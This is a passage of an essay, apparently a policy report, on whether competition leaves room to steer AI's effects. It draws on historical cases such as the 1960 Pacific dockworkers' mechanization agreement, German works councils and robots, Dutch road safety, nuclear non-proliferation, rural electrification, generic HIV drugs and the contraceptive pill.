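But numerical control was also technically better for complex parts. Parsons had been trying to cut curved templates for rotor blades, and new fighter aircraft needed wing panels that were just as difficult to make. Record-playback could only repeat what a machinist did by hand, whereas a computer could calculate a path along as many as five axes. Noble acknowledged in later work that record-playback had technical shortcomings at first. The Air Force therefore had a good reason to back numerical control for aircraft, whatever managers thought of machinists. This reason is weaker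 for the simpler parts that many workshops made. Nobody knows how good record-playback would have become for that work if it had received $62 million in funding.

Even after the design was settled, workplaces used the machines differently. In a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, the head of a company in the industry, argued that small workshops had adopted numerical control because it suited batches of 50 to 2,000 parts. In his experience, this worked only when an experienced machinist was in charge and also planned how to cut the metal. He granted that aerospace firms had separated the planning from the cutting. The journalist James Fallows replied that Kuttner had overestimated how many of the machines were in small workshops, citing a 1983 survey that found 60% of them in plants with more than a hundred employees. Kuttner's workshops may therefore not have been typical,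 but if he described them accurately, the same kind of machine was used with two different divisions of labour.

Noble held that a technology's effects at work depend on its design and then on the relative strength of workers and managers. The case he studied is hardly an example of steering, though, because a military customer and company managers made the main choices and no public rule bound them.

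### What competition leaves open

Dafoe's mechanism removes arrangements that leave a firm or a state weaker than its rivals, and it removes them faster when the disadvantage is larger. An arrangement that causes only a small disadvantage can survive for a long time. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe for 80,000 Hours, remarked that fear of a French invasion does not seem to shape Britain's housing policy.

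Rules on AI are easier to keep if they reduce growth only slightly. Suppose three hypothetical countries start with equal economies. One uses AI freely and grows by 8% a year, one does without AI and grows by 2%, and one taxes and regulates AI and grows by 7.5%. After ten years the unregulated economy is 77% larger than the one without AI, but only 5% larger than the regulated one. After thirty years it is more than five times as large as the one without AI and 15% larger than the regulated one. By then the country without AI can no longer defend itself against its neighbours. The regulated country still can, and its people may think the rules worth the lost growth. But if the rules had reduced growth by three percentage points a year instead of half a point, the unregulated economy would be more than twice as large as the regulated one after thirty years, and the rules would be hard to keep.

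Even if nobody can stop a technology, its effects are not necessarily fixed. Barnett and colleagues nearly concede this. They think a technology with overwhelming advantages cannot be given up entirely, but they write that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible". They make little of this point, although regulating a technology's use is most of what steering its effects requires.

Of the three things people might steer, method is the most exposed to competition. If AI alone does a job as well as a person with an AI assistant, and for less money, a company that keeps the person will lose customers. A national law can bind that company's domestic rivals but not its foreign ones, so it will be hard to protect jobs in software or manufacturing this way. Local services are easier to protect. If Spain required hotels to employ human cleaners, every hotel in Spain would bear the cost, and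 most guests would probably still come. Cleaning is therefore one of the jobs a country could most easily keep for people, whether or not it should, although Barnett and colleagues use it as an example to argue that full automation is inevitable.

How far a country can steer AI's effects depends on how the AI is used. A country gives up little by keeping AI out of exam marking or mortgage decisions, so such rules can last. But it could lose a great deal by keeping AI out of its army or its AI research if its rivals used AI in theirs. Limits on those uses will probably need an agreement between rivals, as limits on nuclear weapons did.

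Competition should least constrain a country's choice of who benefits, because redistributing income leaves most of its productive capacity intact. Denmark and Singapore are both rich and open to trade, and have much the same technology, but Denmark collects more than 40% of its GDP in tax and Singapore less than 20%. Companies can still limit this freedom by moving profits and data centres where taxes are lower.

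Mechanize itself relies on redistribution to support people if wages collapse. Barnett has put the chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years at about one in three. In a post that Drago quotes, the company argued that most people would still live well, because governments already redistribute income on a massive scale. Drago replies that governments invest in their people partly because they need them, and that AI may remove that need.

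## Have agreements and laws changed how and where earlier technologies were used?

In theory, rules can survive competition if they are a small burden or bind all the competitors. Four earlier technologies show how much such rules changed in practice. A union contract governed cargo machinery on the American Pacific coast. German labour law shaped how factories brought in robots. The Dutch rebuilt their streets and changed their traffic laws to make cars less deadly, and a treaty limited which countries could own nuclear weapons. All four technologies kept improving, so the remaining questions are whether outcomes differed and whether the rules were the reason.

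### Cargo machinery on the Pacific docks

In the 1950s dockworkers still moved most cargo by hand, piece by piece. Forklifts, pallets and, from the end of the decade, containers threatened many of their jobs. On the Pacific coast the International Longshore and Warehouse Union, led by Harry Bridges, had won rules that slowed the change by capping the weight of a sling load, setting the size of work gangs and sometimes making dockworkers handle the same cargo twice.

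In October 1960 the union gave up most of these rules in return for money, under the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960). Employers could change working methods, bring in labour-saving machines and stop hiring men they did not need. The agreement still required eight men in the ship's hold when a gang loaded cargo by hand, but only four when machines stowed it. Employers could not use the changes to impose an onerous workload on any individual, and disputes went to arbitration while work continued.

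In return the employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, making $29 million in all. Part of the fund guaranteed dockworkers pay for at least 35 hours a week. The guarantee covered hours lost to the new methods but not hours lost to a slump in trade. Most of the rest went to retirement benefits. A man who retired at 65 with 25 years' service received $7,920 on top of his pension. If the fund ran short, all benefits would shrink in proportion. If the union broke the agreement by stopping work, the employers could hold back up to $13,650 a day, about one day's share of their contributions.

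The union got these terms because it could close the ports along the whole coast, and shippers had few other ways to reach the coast. The agreement also covered all of these ports, so no employer could undercut the others by refusing to pay.

The guarantee of hours never paid out, because cargo volumes grew, partly with shipments for the Vietnam War. This makes it hard to say whether the agreement saved any jobs. The retirement money is much clearer evidence that the agreement had an effect. The employers would have had little reason to pay it if the union had had no restrictions to give up in return, so the agreement did change who benefited from the machines.

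It did so only for some of the workforce. The guarantee and the retirement benefits went to "present fully registered" men. According to the Wikipedia article *Mechanization and Modernization Agreement 1960*, fully registered "A" men had first call on work and could claim everything in the agreement, while partially registered "B" men could claim only the ordinary benefits of the union contract, such as welfare. B men and casual workers later lost their jobs, while the agreement gave members security. The two groups worked in the same ports with the same machines under different rules and fared differently, which is close to what the test for steering requires. But the A men already had first call on work before 1960, so the agreement can explain only part of the difference.

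By 1971 many members thought Bridges had settled for too little, and they went on strike for more than 130 days, partly to win the work of packing containers. But the basic bargain survived. A contract that settled a dispute in 2002 again gave employers the right to install labour-saving technology and guaranteed every unionised dockworker a job until retirement, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal's *Shippers Hail Right to Modernize, But Gain Offset by Richer Pensions*. Employers did not have to replace clerks who retired, so the contract protected current workers while allowing their jobs to disappear after they left.

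American printers had made a similar choice seventy years earlier. The Linotype, which the New York Tribune first used in 1886, let an operator at a keyboard set type several times as fast as a compositor could by hand. The International Typographical Union accepted the machine but insisted that union shops give the keyboards to its own trained printers, although some employers had hoped to hire cheaper typists. It also pressed for a shorter working day. Most hand compositors who wanted to move to the machines could. After a long strike that began in 1905, most of the union's members won an eight-hour day.

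The printers were also lucky in their market. Faster typesetting made newspapers and books cheaper, so people bought many more of them and publishers needed more type. A good typesetter also had to spell, punctuate and lay out a page, which gave employers a reason to keep experienced printers whatever the union wanted. The printers lost both advantages when computers took over typesetting in the 1970s. In 1974 the New York printers let The New York Times and the Daily News automate in return for lifetime jobs for the existing staff. Those printers kept their pay, but the newspapers trained no successors, and the union merged into a larger one in the 1980s. Some recent union contracts on AI follow the same pattern.

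Both unions slightly changed how the machines were used and had much more influence over who benefited from them. Neither could do much for people who had not yet joined the trade when the machines arrived.

### Industrial robots in the United States and Germany

An industrial robot is a machine that needs no operator and that a factory can reprogram for different manual tasks, such as welding, painting or packing. By 2024 factories worldwide had 4.66 million of them, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). American and German factories bought much the same robots, but the effects on employment seem to have differed.

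Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, estimated the effect of robots on American jobs by comparing commuting zones, the areas within which people travel to work. Nobody had counted the robots in each zone, so they took the growth in robots in each of 19 industries and assigned it to zones according to how many people there had worked in that industry before the robots came. A zone full of car factories therefore counts as more exposed than one full of hotels. But American factories may buy robots for reasons that also affect jobs, such as bad labour relations. To avoid this problem, Acemoglu and Restrepo used the pattern of robot adoption in European countries, which was ahead of that in the United States and unconnected to local American troubles.

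The United States added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. In the average area, this reduced the share of people in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%, compared with an area with no robots. That is about six jobs lost per robot, including jobs in local shops and services that lost customers. Gains elsewhere in the country offset some of this loss, because robots make goods cheaper for everyone. Acemoglu and Restrepo used an economic model to account for these gains and estimated a national loss of about 3.3 jobs per robot. The local estimate is based more directly on data than the national one.

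*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied the same method to 402 German counties between 1994 and 2014. Germany used far more robots than the United States, and the average county gained 4.6 per thousand workers. Each robot displaced about 1.7 manufacturing jobs, but services gained about two, mostly in companies that serve other businesses, such as cleaning, security and IT. Total employment hardly changed. The estimated gain in services is imprecise and could be zero within the study's more cautious margin of error. Even at the pessimistic end of that margin, total employment would have fallen by about three jobs per robot, half the American local figure.

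German factory workers who already had jobs became more likely to stay with their employer when robots arrived. Most of the additional workers who stayed moved to a different occupation in the same plant, usually one that paid better. Young people bore most of the adjustment because factories hired fewer of them. They found work in services instead, and more of them went to university. Workers who did have to leave their employer lost a good deal of income. This resembles what happened on the docks, though young Germans had better alternatives than the B men.

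Labour institutions could explain the German result. Dauth and colleagues found that each additional robot per thousand workers reduced manufacturing employment by 0.75% in regions where union membership was below the median and by 0.26% where it was above. Workers' tendency to stay with the same employer was also twice as strong in the more unionised regions. But the margins of error for the two employment estimates overlap, and Dauth and colleagues do not claim that unions caused the difference, since the regions may differ in other ways.

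Works councils are a more specific candidate. Employees in any German plant with at least five permanent staff may elect one. The council can veto a dismissal unless a labour court overrules it, and has a say over working hours and monitoring. About 41% of German workers had one in 2015. *Organized Labor Versus Robots* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) studied plants that bought their first robots between 2015 and 2018. It compared their workers with similar workers in plants without robots, separately for plants with and without councils, and then compared the two differences.

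When robots arrived, workers in plants with councils became about four percentage points more likely to keep their jobs, while workers in plants without councils saw no such gain. Older workers and those in routine manual jobs also earned about 3.5% more than they would have without a council, mainly because they avoided pay cuts. Plants with councils bought better robots rather than fewer, and their productivity grew faster afterwards. The share of workers in training was about five percentage points higher in plants with councils than in other plants. This gap grew to fifteen points while the robots were coming in, then shrank again.

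This is the best evidence in the robot case because it compares the same technology in the same country under different arrangements, and adoption was no lower in plants with a council. One weakness is that employees have to ask for a council, so the plants that have one differ from the rest. They are usually much larger, for instance. Findeisen and colleagues adjusted for the differences they could measure, but a plant whose workers organise may also have managers who prefer to retrain people. The other weakness is that the protective effect disappeared where replacements were hard to find, since managers there wanted to keep their staff anyway. A council therefore matters most to workers who are easy to replace.

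Seats on company boards probably don't explain much. In 1994 Germany abruptly stopped requiring new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees to give workers' representatives a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. Existing corporations had to keep those seats for good. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, compared companies founded just before the change with companies founded just after. Being founded a few months earlier or later should not otherwise matter much, so this is a cleaner test than any comparison of plants with and without councils.

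The seats had no effect on wages or on the share of income that went to workers. They also did not deter investment, as some economists had predicted they would. Companies with worker directors owned 40 to 50 percent more long-term capital, such as buildings and machinery, and they outsourced less. Shareholders could always outvote the workers' representatives, and companies with or without worker directors could have works councils, so the study measures only the added effect of a minority of seats. It did not examine layoffs after robots arrived.

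Much of the gap between the two countries may be unrelated to worker representation. Dauth and colleagues found that robots in the car industry accounted for the new service jobs. German carmakers export a large share of what they make, so when robots cut their costs, they could sell more abroad and buy more services at home. Japan also makes cars for the world, and *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* reports, from work by Adachi and colleagues, that cheaper robots increased employment in the Japanese industries that adopted them. A four-percentage-point difference in job retention is too small to explain why one country lost six jobs per robot and the other lost none. German law changed how plants brought in robots and which workers were harmed, but whether it changed the total number of jobs is much less certain.

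### Cars in the Netherlands and the United States

*Sustainable Safety in the Netherlands* (Shi, Methoxha and colleagues, 2021) reports that around 1970 about 250 people per million died on the roads each year in both the Netherlands and the United States. By 2019 the Dutch rate had fallen to 34 per million and the American rate to about 110. The lowest American rate on record was 103, in 2014.

The Dutch had been moving toward American-style reliance on cars. Traffic increased sevenfold between 1950 and 1970, and cities gave up cycling space to cars. In the early 1970s, parents and children protested under the slogan "Stop de Kindermoord", or "Stop the child murder". The 1973 oil crisis gave them an opportunity, because the government was already closing roads to cars on some Sundays to save fuel.

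The national government then paid for experiments. In 1976 it tested bends, narrow stretches and other obstacles to slow drivers on residential streets in two cities. By law, walkers and playing children could use the full width of such a street, called a woonerf or "living yard", and cars had to go at walking pace. The government also built demonstration cycle routes in The Hague and Tilburg, and later a whole network in Delft. American engineers, by contrast, mostly designed local streets like highways because they believed wider, straighter roads were safer, according to Streetsblog USA's *The Origins of Holland’s ‘Stop Murdering Children’ Street Safety Movement* (2013).

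In the early 1990s the Dutch adopted a programme called Sustainable Safety, which starts from the assumption that people make mistakes and break rules. Each road should serve either through traffic or local life, not both. Where cars share a street with pedestrians or cyclists, they should go slowly enough that a collision is unlikely to kill, and where they go fast, cyclists should have a separate path. Shi and colleagues cite an estimate that these measures reduced road deaths by 30% between 1998 and 2007, compared with what would have happened without them.

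Americans drive more, which could explain why they die more often on the roads, but they also drove more in 1970. The table lists the death rates alongside the distance motor vehicles travelled, using rounded official figures.

| | Netherlands, 1970 | United States, 1970 | Netherlands, 2019 | United States, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road deaths per million people | 250 | 250 | 34 | 110 |
| Kilometres driven per person | 3,500 | 8,700 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
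| Road deaths per billion kilometres | 71 | 29 | 4 | 7 |

In 1970 the United States and the Netherlands had the same rate of road deaths per head. The rates then diverged because deaths per kilometre driven fell by a factor of about seventeen in the Netherlands and about four in the United States. Driving distance can't explain the divergence, because Americans drove two and a half times as far per person as the Dutch in 1970 and about twice as far in 2019. That extra driving does, however, account for more than half of the present gap in deaths per head. Similarly, Shi and colleagues describe Australia as about as dependent on cars as the United States, yet its death rate is less than half the American one.

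SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, is more modest about the national record in *Dutch road safety in an international perspective* (2021). It ranks the Netherlands eighth for deaths per head and only tenth of 23 countries for deaths per distance travelled, which it considers the better measure. This is partly because the Dutch correct their figures for deaths that the police failed to register, which most countries don't do properly. But progress has also stalled. SWOV reports that Dutch road deaths fell by just 5% between 2010 and 2020, while Greece and Norway halved theirs.

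Street design also cannot explain all of the earlier fall. Dutch road deaths dropped from 3,264 in 1972 to 2,321 in 1975, before the first woonerf experiments started. In those years the Netherlands set a legal alcohol limit for drivers and made helmets compulsory on mopeds and seat belts compulsory in the front of cars. The oil crisis also made people drive less and more carefully. No American state required adults to wear seat belts until 1984. In *Why is road safety in the U.S. not on par with Sweden, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands*, Luoma and Sivak (2014) attributed the American lag to drunk driving, speeding and low seat belt use as well as to distance driven. Their first recommendation was to lower the legal alcohol limit.

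These are rules about how people use cars, so they count in favour of steering, but they are weaker evidence that narrow streets and cycle paths made the difference. The best evidence for that is the death rate among people outside cars, because slower traffic and separate paths protect them while seat belts and airbags do not. Shi and colleagues estimated deaths per million users of each form of transport. Among people who walk, the Dutch figure fell from 434 in 1970 to 22 in 2019, while the American figure rose from 590 to 686. The American estimate counts only people who walk to work, so it may be two or three times too high, but even a third of it would be ten times the Dutch figure. Among cyclists, the Dutch figure fell from 148 to 33 and the American one from 741 to 486.

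This case passes the test most convincingly of the four. Both countries had the same technology, and carmakers kept improving it. The Dutch also kept driving, covering more than twice as far per person in 2019 as in 1970. The rules were also easy to maintain despite competition, because a street in Delft has no foreign competitors and a town that slows its traffic loses little business to one that doesn't.

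### Nuclear weapons

In 1963 four countries had nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. That February the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told President John F. Kennedy that at least eight more might get them within a decade, and named China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. A month later Kennedy warned the public of a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. In 1966 the British analyst Leonard Beaton thought the number of potential nuclear states could reach 32 by 1995.

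Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, according to the Washington Examiner's *We are closer to nuclear war than at any time since 1962* (2026). China, India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea have joined the original four. South Africa built a small arsenal and then dismantled it. So four of the eight countries on McNamara's list got the bomb, and Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany did not.

Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, reviewed six decades of forecasts of nuclear proliferation and found that they were usually too high. He partly blames a habit of asking which countries could build a bomb rather than which ones wanted to. A 1960 study, for example, counted 12 countries that could make a few bombs within five years, judging mainly by their technology and industry. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, showed the same technological determinism when he wrote in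 1960 that every country able to make the bomb had done so. Only four countries had made one by then, and Canada was able to but had not.

The main rule is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let inspectors check their civilian nuclear plants. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament. The treaty has 191 members, according to Brookings' *Will Putin’s invasion spur nuclear proliferation*. It limits what countries may use nuclear technology for. About thirty countries run nuclear power stations, but most may not use the same science to make weapons.

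The treaty probably did not produce this result alone. Canada and Sweden had largely decided against the bomb before the treaty opened for signature. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and all have nuclear weapons, but this is weak evidence of the treaty's effect, because a country that wants the bomb has good reason to stay out. Membership did not always stop governments that wanted the bomb. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme as a member, and North Korea joined, cheated and announced its withdrawal in 2003.

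The superpowers' other policies probably mattered more. American intelligence reported in 1960 that European allies would go without their own bombs as long as they could trust the United States to defend them. Yusuf treats such guarantees as a major restraint, along with the threat of punishment. In the 1970s the United States threatened to withdraw support that Taiwan and South Korea depended on unless they gave up their weapons programmes. More recently, foreign powers used force or diplomatic pressure to stop weapons programmes in Iraq, Libya and Syria. But a guarantee was not always enough. France built a bomb even though it belonged to the same alliance as West Germany.

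Some countries also had their own reasons. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, former US Air Force secretary Thomas Reed attributed the Swedish and Swiss decisions to high costs, and those of Argentina and Brazil to the end of the Cold War. The Washington Examiner column claims that 186 countries are technically unable to build a warhead, but that cannot be true of countries such as Japan and Germany, which have had the necessary industry for decades.

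On the spread of weapons, the case passes the test in part. Japan and France had access to the same technology, but France built nuclear weapons and Japan did not, in large part because they were under different arrangements. The treaty made restraint easier to keep up, because inspections let a country check that its neighbours were keeping their promises too. Meanwhile, the countries that had nuclear weapons kept advancing the technology, from bombs dropped by aircraft to submarine missiles with several warheads each. But the two most powerful states in the world backed these rules, and both wanted to keep the bomb to themselves.

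No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945. Deterrence, the fear of retaliation, explains well why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other. It explains less well why nuclear powers held back against opponents who had no nuclear weapons. The United States fought to a stalemate in Korea and lost in Vietnam, the Soviet Union failed in Afghanistan, and Britain fought Argentina over the Falkland Islands, all without using the bomb.

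The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes this restraint to a nuclear taboo, a shared belief that using the weapons is simply wrong. American officials did worry about how the world would judge them, but they also had practical reasons to hold back. Guerrillas in a jungle are a poor target for a nuclear bomb, the Soviet Union or China might have entered the war, and using the bomb once would have made it easier for others to use it later. The taboo may be weaker among the public than among officials. In a survey experiment that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, nearly 60% of Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers.

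Luck also played some part in avoiding nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, officers on a Soviet submarine under pressure from American warships considered firing a nuclear torpedo. Nobody can compare our history with that of a world that had the same weapons but no taboo against using them. No nuclear power has accepted a binding ban on all use of its nuclear weapons. The long period without nuclear war is therefore much weaker evidence for steering than the small number of countries that have the bomb.

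## Have institutions changed who gained from earlier technologies?

The Pacific dockworkers' union won its members a share of the gains from machines that did their work. Institutions have also spread a technology's gains by letting more people use it. American farmers got electricity decades after engineers knew how to deliver it, Africans with HIV got drugs that patients in rich countries already took, and young unmarried American women got the contraceptive pill several years after married women did. In each case, a rule or a public body changed who could use the technology, though how much this changed people's lives is less clear.

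### Electricity for American farms

By 1930 about 85% of nonfarm homes in America had electricity, but fewer than 10% of farms did (Lewis and Severnini 2017, *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification*). Cost was the main obstacle. By 1915 engineers could send power 100 miles, and most farmers lived within that distance of a generating station, according to the official history *Rural Lines—USA*. But a mile of line reached only about three customers in the country, compared with the 50 to 200 it could serve in a city, and farmers usually had to pay $2,000 to $3,000 a mile for it. Germany, where farmhouses stood closer together, had connected about 90% of its farms by the mid-1930s.

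In May 1935 President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) to lend money for rural power lines. As Kitchens and Fishback (2013) recount in *Flip the Switch*, many private utilities did not apply because they thought they would lose money at the low rates the REA required. About 90% of the funds went to cooperatives, nonprofit companies that farmers joined for $5 and owned together. A cooperative could borrow for 25 years at about 3%, when farm mortgage rates were about 5%. It usually bought its power wholesale from an existing utility, and if the utility asked too much, the REA could lend it money to build its own power station. The REA's engineers also found ways to space the poles farther apart and build lines faster, which cut the cost of a line from $2,000 a mile to $850.

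By the Rural Electrification Administration's count, the share of farms with electricity rose from 10.9% in 1935 to more than 30% in 1940, more than 77% in 1950 and over 90% in 1953.

Kitchens and Fishback compared 1,377 thinly populated counties to see whether farm output, land values and other measures did better over the 1930s where the REA had lent more per farm. The REA preferred places near the existing grid, where borrowers were more likely to repay, so Kitchens and Fishback adjusted for distance to power stations and lines. They also adjusted for other New Deal spending. They found that the counties that later got loans had not already been growing faster in the 1920s.

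The average loan, $77 per farm in 1967 prices, raised the value of output per farm by about 5%. Farm output still fell because of the Depression, but by 5% over the decade instead of about 10%. The loans also accounted for roughly 13% of the decline in infant mortality in these counties, but had only small effects on local shops and factories. The low interest amounted to a subsidy of about 19% of the average loan's value. Nearly all borrowers repaid, so the programme cost taxpayers little.

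Lewis and Severnini studied 2,162 rural counties over a longer period, using the opening of large power stations to estimate the effects of electricity. Companies placed the stations to suit cities and to be near fuel and water, and rural customers took less than a tenth of the power, so a county's own prospects probably had little to do with whether a station opened nearby. When one did, farmland prices, house prices and rents rose, while local wages hardly changed. From the land prices, Lewis and Severnini calculated that farmers would typically have given up 24% of their annual income to have electricity. About 60% of the benefit came from better living conditions at home, where pumped water and washing machines saved hours of work, and the rest from more productive farming.

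They also found that counties that got electricity early had 15% more people in 2000 than similar counties that got it late. Some of the additional people would otherwise have lived in other counties, so not all of the difference is a gain for the country.

These estimates measure the value of electricity from any supplier, so they don't isolate what the REA achieved. They also suggest that some of the gain went to landowners. About two in five American farmers were tenants in 1935, and a tenant whose rent went up when the farm got electricity kept only part of the benefit.

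Private companies might have connected the farms anyway. The historian Richard Hirsh thinks popular accounts give the government too much credit, and points out that utilities quadrupled the number of farms they served between 1923 and 1933. Cater (2023), in a review of Hirsh's *Powering American Farms*, objects that he too often takes the companies at their word. The utilities spent very little on farms before 1935, and took an interest mainly because they feared publicly owned power.

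The share of farms with electricity rose from 3.2% in 1925 to 10% in 1930, then almost stopped rising in the Depression. As a rough estimate, if utilities had resumed their late-1920s pace in 1935, about 31% of farms would have had electricity by 1950 instead of 77%. The 31% is probably too low, since farmers grew much richer in the 1940s and more of them could have paid. Most farms would probably have got electricity eventually, but many would have got it a decade or more later than they did.

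Private firms connected more farms than the REA did until 1950, according to the bookseller Woodslane's description of Hirsh's book. But some of these firms were reacting to the REA. In *Electrifying Rural America* (Sablik 2020), Kitchens says that power companies may have expected to expand into the countryside at their own pace, until the cooperatives began to compete for unclaimed territory. According to Glaser's (2023) review, Hirsh himself describes how this competition benefited customers.

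A power line helps only people who can afford to use it. In Rwanda, Masselus and colleagues (2024) studied 41 communities that had joined the grid up to ten years earlier. Almost half of their households still had no connection, and electricity use was low and had not grown. The REA had also lent American farmers money to wire their homes and buy appliances. Sablik cites research by the economists Kenneth Lee, Edward Miguel and Catherine Wolfram that found these loans crucial to the REA's success.

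### HIV medicines

From 1996, combinations of three antiretroviral drugs turned HIV from a fatal infection into a manageable one for people who could get them. In 2000 a year's supply cost $10,000 to $15,000, and about one in a thousand Africans with HIV had access to treatment. The drugs cost far less to make, but the companies that owned the patents could charge so much because nobody else could sell them.

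India was an exception because its patent law protected a method of making a medicine but not the medicine itself. An Indian company could legally sell a copy of a drug if it found another way to make it. In February 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a three-drug AIDS combination to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) for $350 per patient per year, and to governments for $600. The same drugs cost $10,400 in the United States, according to *Pressure for cheaper AIDS drugs increases* in The Scientist.

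Other countries' patents could still keep Cipla's pills out. *AIDS and Drug Companies* (2001), in the Jesuit magazine America, described a campaign by MSF, Oxfam and the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power to make companies cut their prices and to let poor countries import generic copies without trade penalties. In April 2001, 39 drug companies dropped a lawsuit against a South African law that allowed cheaper imports. That November, World Trade Organization members affirmed that a government may protect public health by issuing a compulsory licence, which lets another company make a patented drug without the owner's consent.

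*A Dollar A Day*, a study of how the market for these drugs developed, divides the fall in price into three stages. Between 2000 and 2001 the price fell to about $1,000, because activists persuaded the patent owners to offer charitable prices to pilot projects. By 2003 it had fallen to about $350 as a market for generics developed. It reached $140 by 2005, after the Clinton Foundation pooled several countries' orders to bargain with generic makers. The oldest combination cost $61 by 2011, according to MSF's *Untangling the Web* (2011).

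The campaigners' influence on the first stage is hard to separate from Cipla's, since patent owners and generic makers were cutting their prices at the same time. MSF (2001) credited both international pressure and generic competition. Tenofovir, a newer drug, offers better evidence that competition mattered. An earlier edition of MSF's price guide shows that when the oldest combination cost $87 a year, treatments based on tenofovir cost between two and eleven times as much. Tenofovir's owner, Gilead, let Indian companies make it for a 5% royalty, according to The Independent's *Generic drugs bring down costs in poorest countries*. By 2018 most combinations that included it cost under $100 in sub-Saharan Africa, UNAIDS reported in *Big drops in the cost of antiretroviral medicines* (2021). Larger orders also helped bring prices down.

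Lower prices let donors treat far more people with the same money. Ten million dollars bought a year's drugs for 1,000 people at $10,000 each, about 28,600 at $350 and about 164,000 at $61. But even $350 was more than most African governments spent on a person's health in a year, so somebody else had to pay. Most of the money came from the Global Fund, an international body that began work in 2002, and PEPFAR, an American programme that President George W. Bush announced in 2003. By the end of 2006 about two million people in developing countries were taking the drugs, more than five times as many as in 2001 but still only about a quarter of those who needed them. By 2023 about 30 million people worldwide were taking them.

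Critics of generic copying argue that it helps today's patients but harms future ones. Companies pay for research because a patent lets them charge high prices if a drug succeeds, so weaker patents should mean fewer new drugs. If copying HIV drugs had this effect, poor countries gained access to them by slowing medical progress, and the case would not count as steering.

The companies probably lost little, though. Africa accounted for only about 1% of world drug sales around 2000, and hardly any Africans with HIV could have paid $10,000 a year. The companies kept their high prices in the United States and Europe, where they made most of their money, and they kept developing HIV drugs. In 2025 American regulators approved Gilead's lenacapavir, an injection that prevents infection for six months. Its list price in the United States is more than $28,000 a year, while generic makers with licences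 from Gilead plan to sell it for about $40 a year in 120 poorer countries from 2027.

This evidence doesn't rule out that generic copying reduced research, because nobody can count the drugs that companies decided not to develop. That objection would be much stronger against a rule that also ended high prices in rich countries. It also has some force for diseases such as sleeping sickness, which have no rich patients to pay for research. But drug companies had little reason to work on those diseases even under strong patents, which is why governments and charities fund much of that research.

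### The contraceptive pill

American regulators approved the pill in 1960. By 1965, 41% of married women under 30 who used contraception were taking it (Goldin and Katz, 2002, *The Power of the Pill*). Single women had to wait longer. Until the late 1960s, no state allowed doctors to prescribe the pill to an unmarried minor without her parents' consent, and in most states people were minors until 21. Some women got it by pretending to be engaged or to have irregular periods.

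The states then changed their rules at different times. By 1972 most had lowered the age of majority to 18, and many let "mature minors" consent to contraception at a younger age. Among women who later graduated from college, about 10% of those born in 1945 first took the pill between 18 and 20, compared with 30% of those born in 1950.

Goldin and Katz thought the pill could affect careers in two ways. The direct effect was to make long training less risky. In typical use, about 3% of women on the pill become pregnant in a year, compared with 12% of those who rely on condoms and 20% of those who use a diaphragm. If these risks stay constant, a student has about a 9% chance of becoming pregnant during a three-year law degree if she takes the pill, 32% if she relies on condoms and 49% if she uses a diaphragm. The indirect effect was that when many couples put off marriage, a woman who waited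 until she had qualified still had plenty of men to choose from.

The two trends coincided. Women made up 10% of first-year law students in 1970 and 36% in 1980. Almost half of the female graduates born in 1950 married before 23, but fewer than 30% of those born in 1957 did. Feminism and new laws against discrimination could also explain these changes, so Goldin and Katz compared women of the same age in different states. A woman who turned 18 just after her state changed its law could get the pill at college, while a woman born on the same day in another state might have to wait until 21. If women in the states that changed their laws married later or entered the professions more often, and the states were otherwise on similar paths, the law was probably the reason.

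In *The Power of the Pill* (2002), Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz estimated that legal access to the pill at 18 reduced the share of female graduates who married before 23 by about two percentage points. They also estimated that access helped more women enter professions such as law and medicine. Martha Bailey applied the same approach to women in general in *More Power to the Pill* (2006). She found that women with legal access before 21 were less likely to have a child before 22 and more likely to have a paid job in their late twenties. Young women's participation in the labour force rose by 20 percentage points between 1970 and 1990, and she estimated that early access explained about three of those points.

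The comparison has a serious weakness, because abortion became legal at about the same time. If a state lowered its age of majority in 1972 and the Supreme Court legalised abortion there in 1973, a 19-year-old gained access to both the pill and abortion within about a year. If she then delayed marriage, either could be the reason.

Myers (2017), in *The Power of Abortion Policy*, tried to separate the effects of the pill from those of abortion. She corrected the dates of the state laws and distinguished three situations for each: nobody could legally get it, only adults could get it confidentially, or young unmarried women could too. The pill seemed to have changed young women's sexual behaviour but had little effect on when they married or had children. Access to abortion led many of them to delay both. In a 2021 brief to the Supreme Court, economists gave her estimates as 34% fewer teenage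 mothers and 20% fewer teenage brides.

Her results undermine the claim that the pill delayed marriage, but they count less against the claim that it affected careers. *The Economic Effects of Contraceptive Access*, a review by the Institute for Women's Policy Research, notes that a girl who expects to control when she has children may plan a longer education, even if she would not have become pregnant without contraception.

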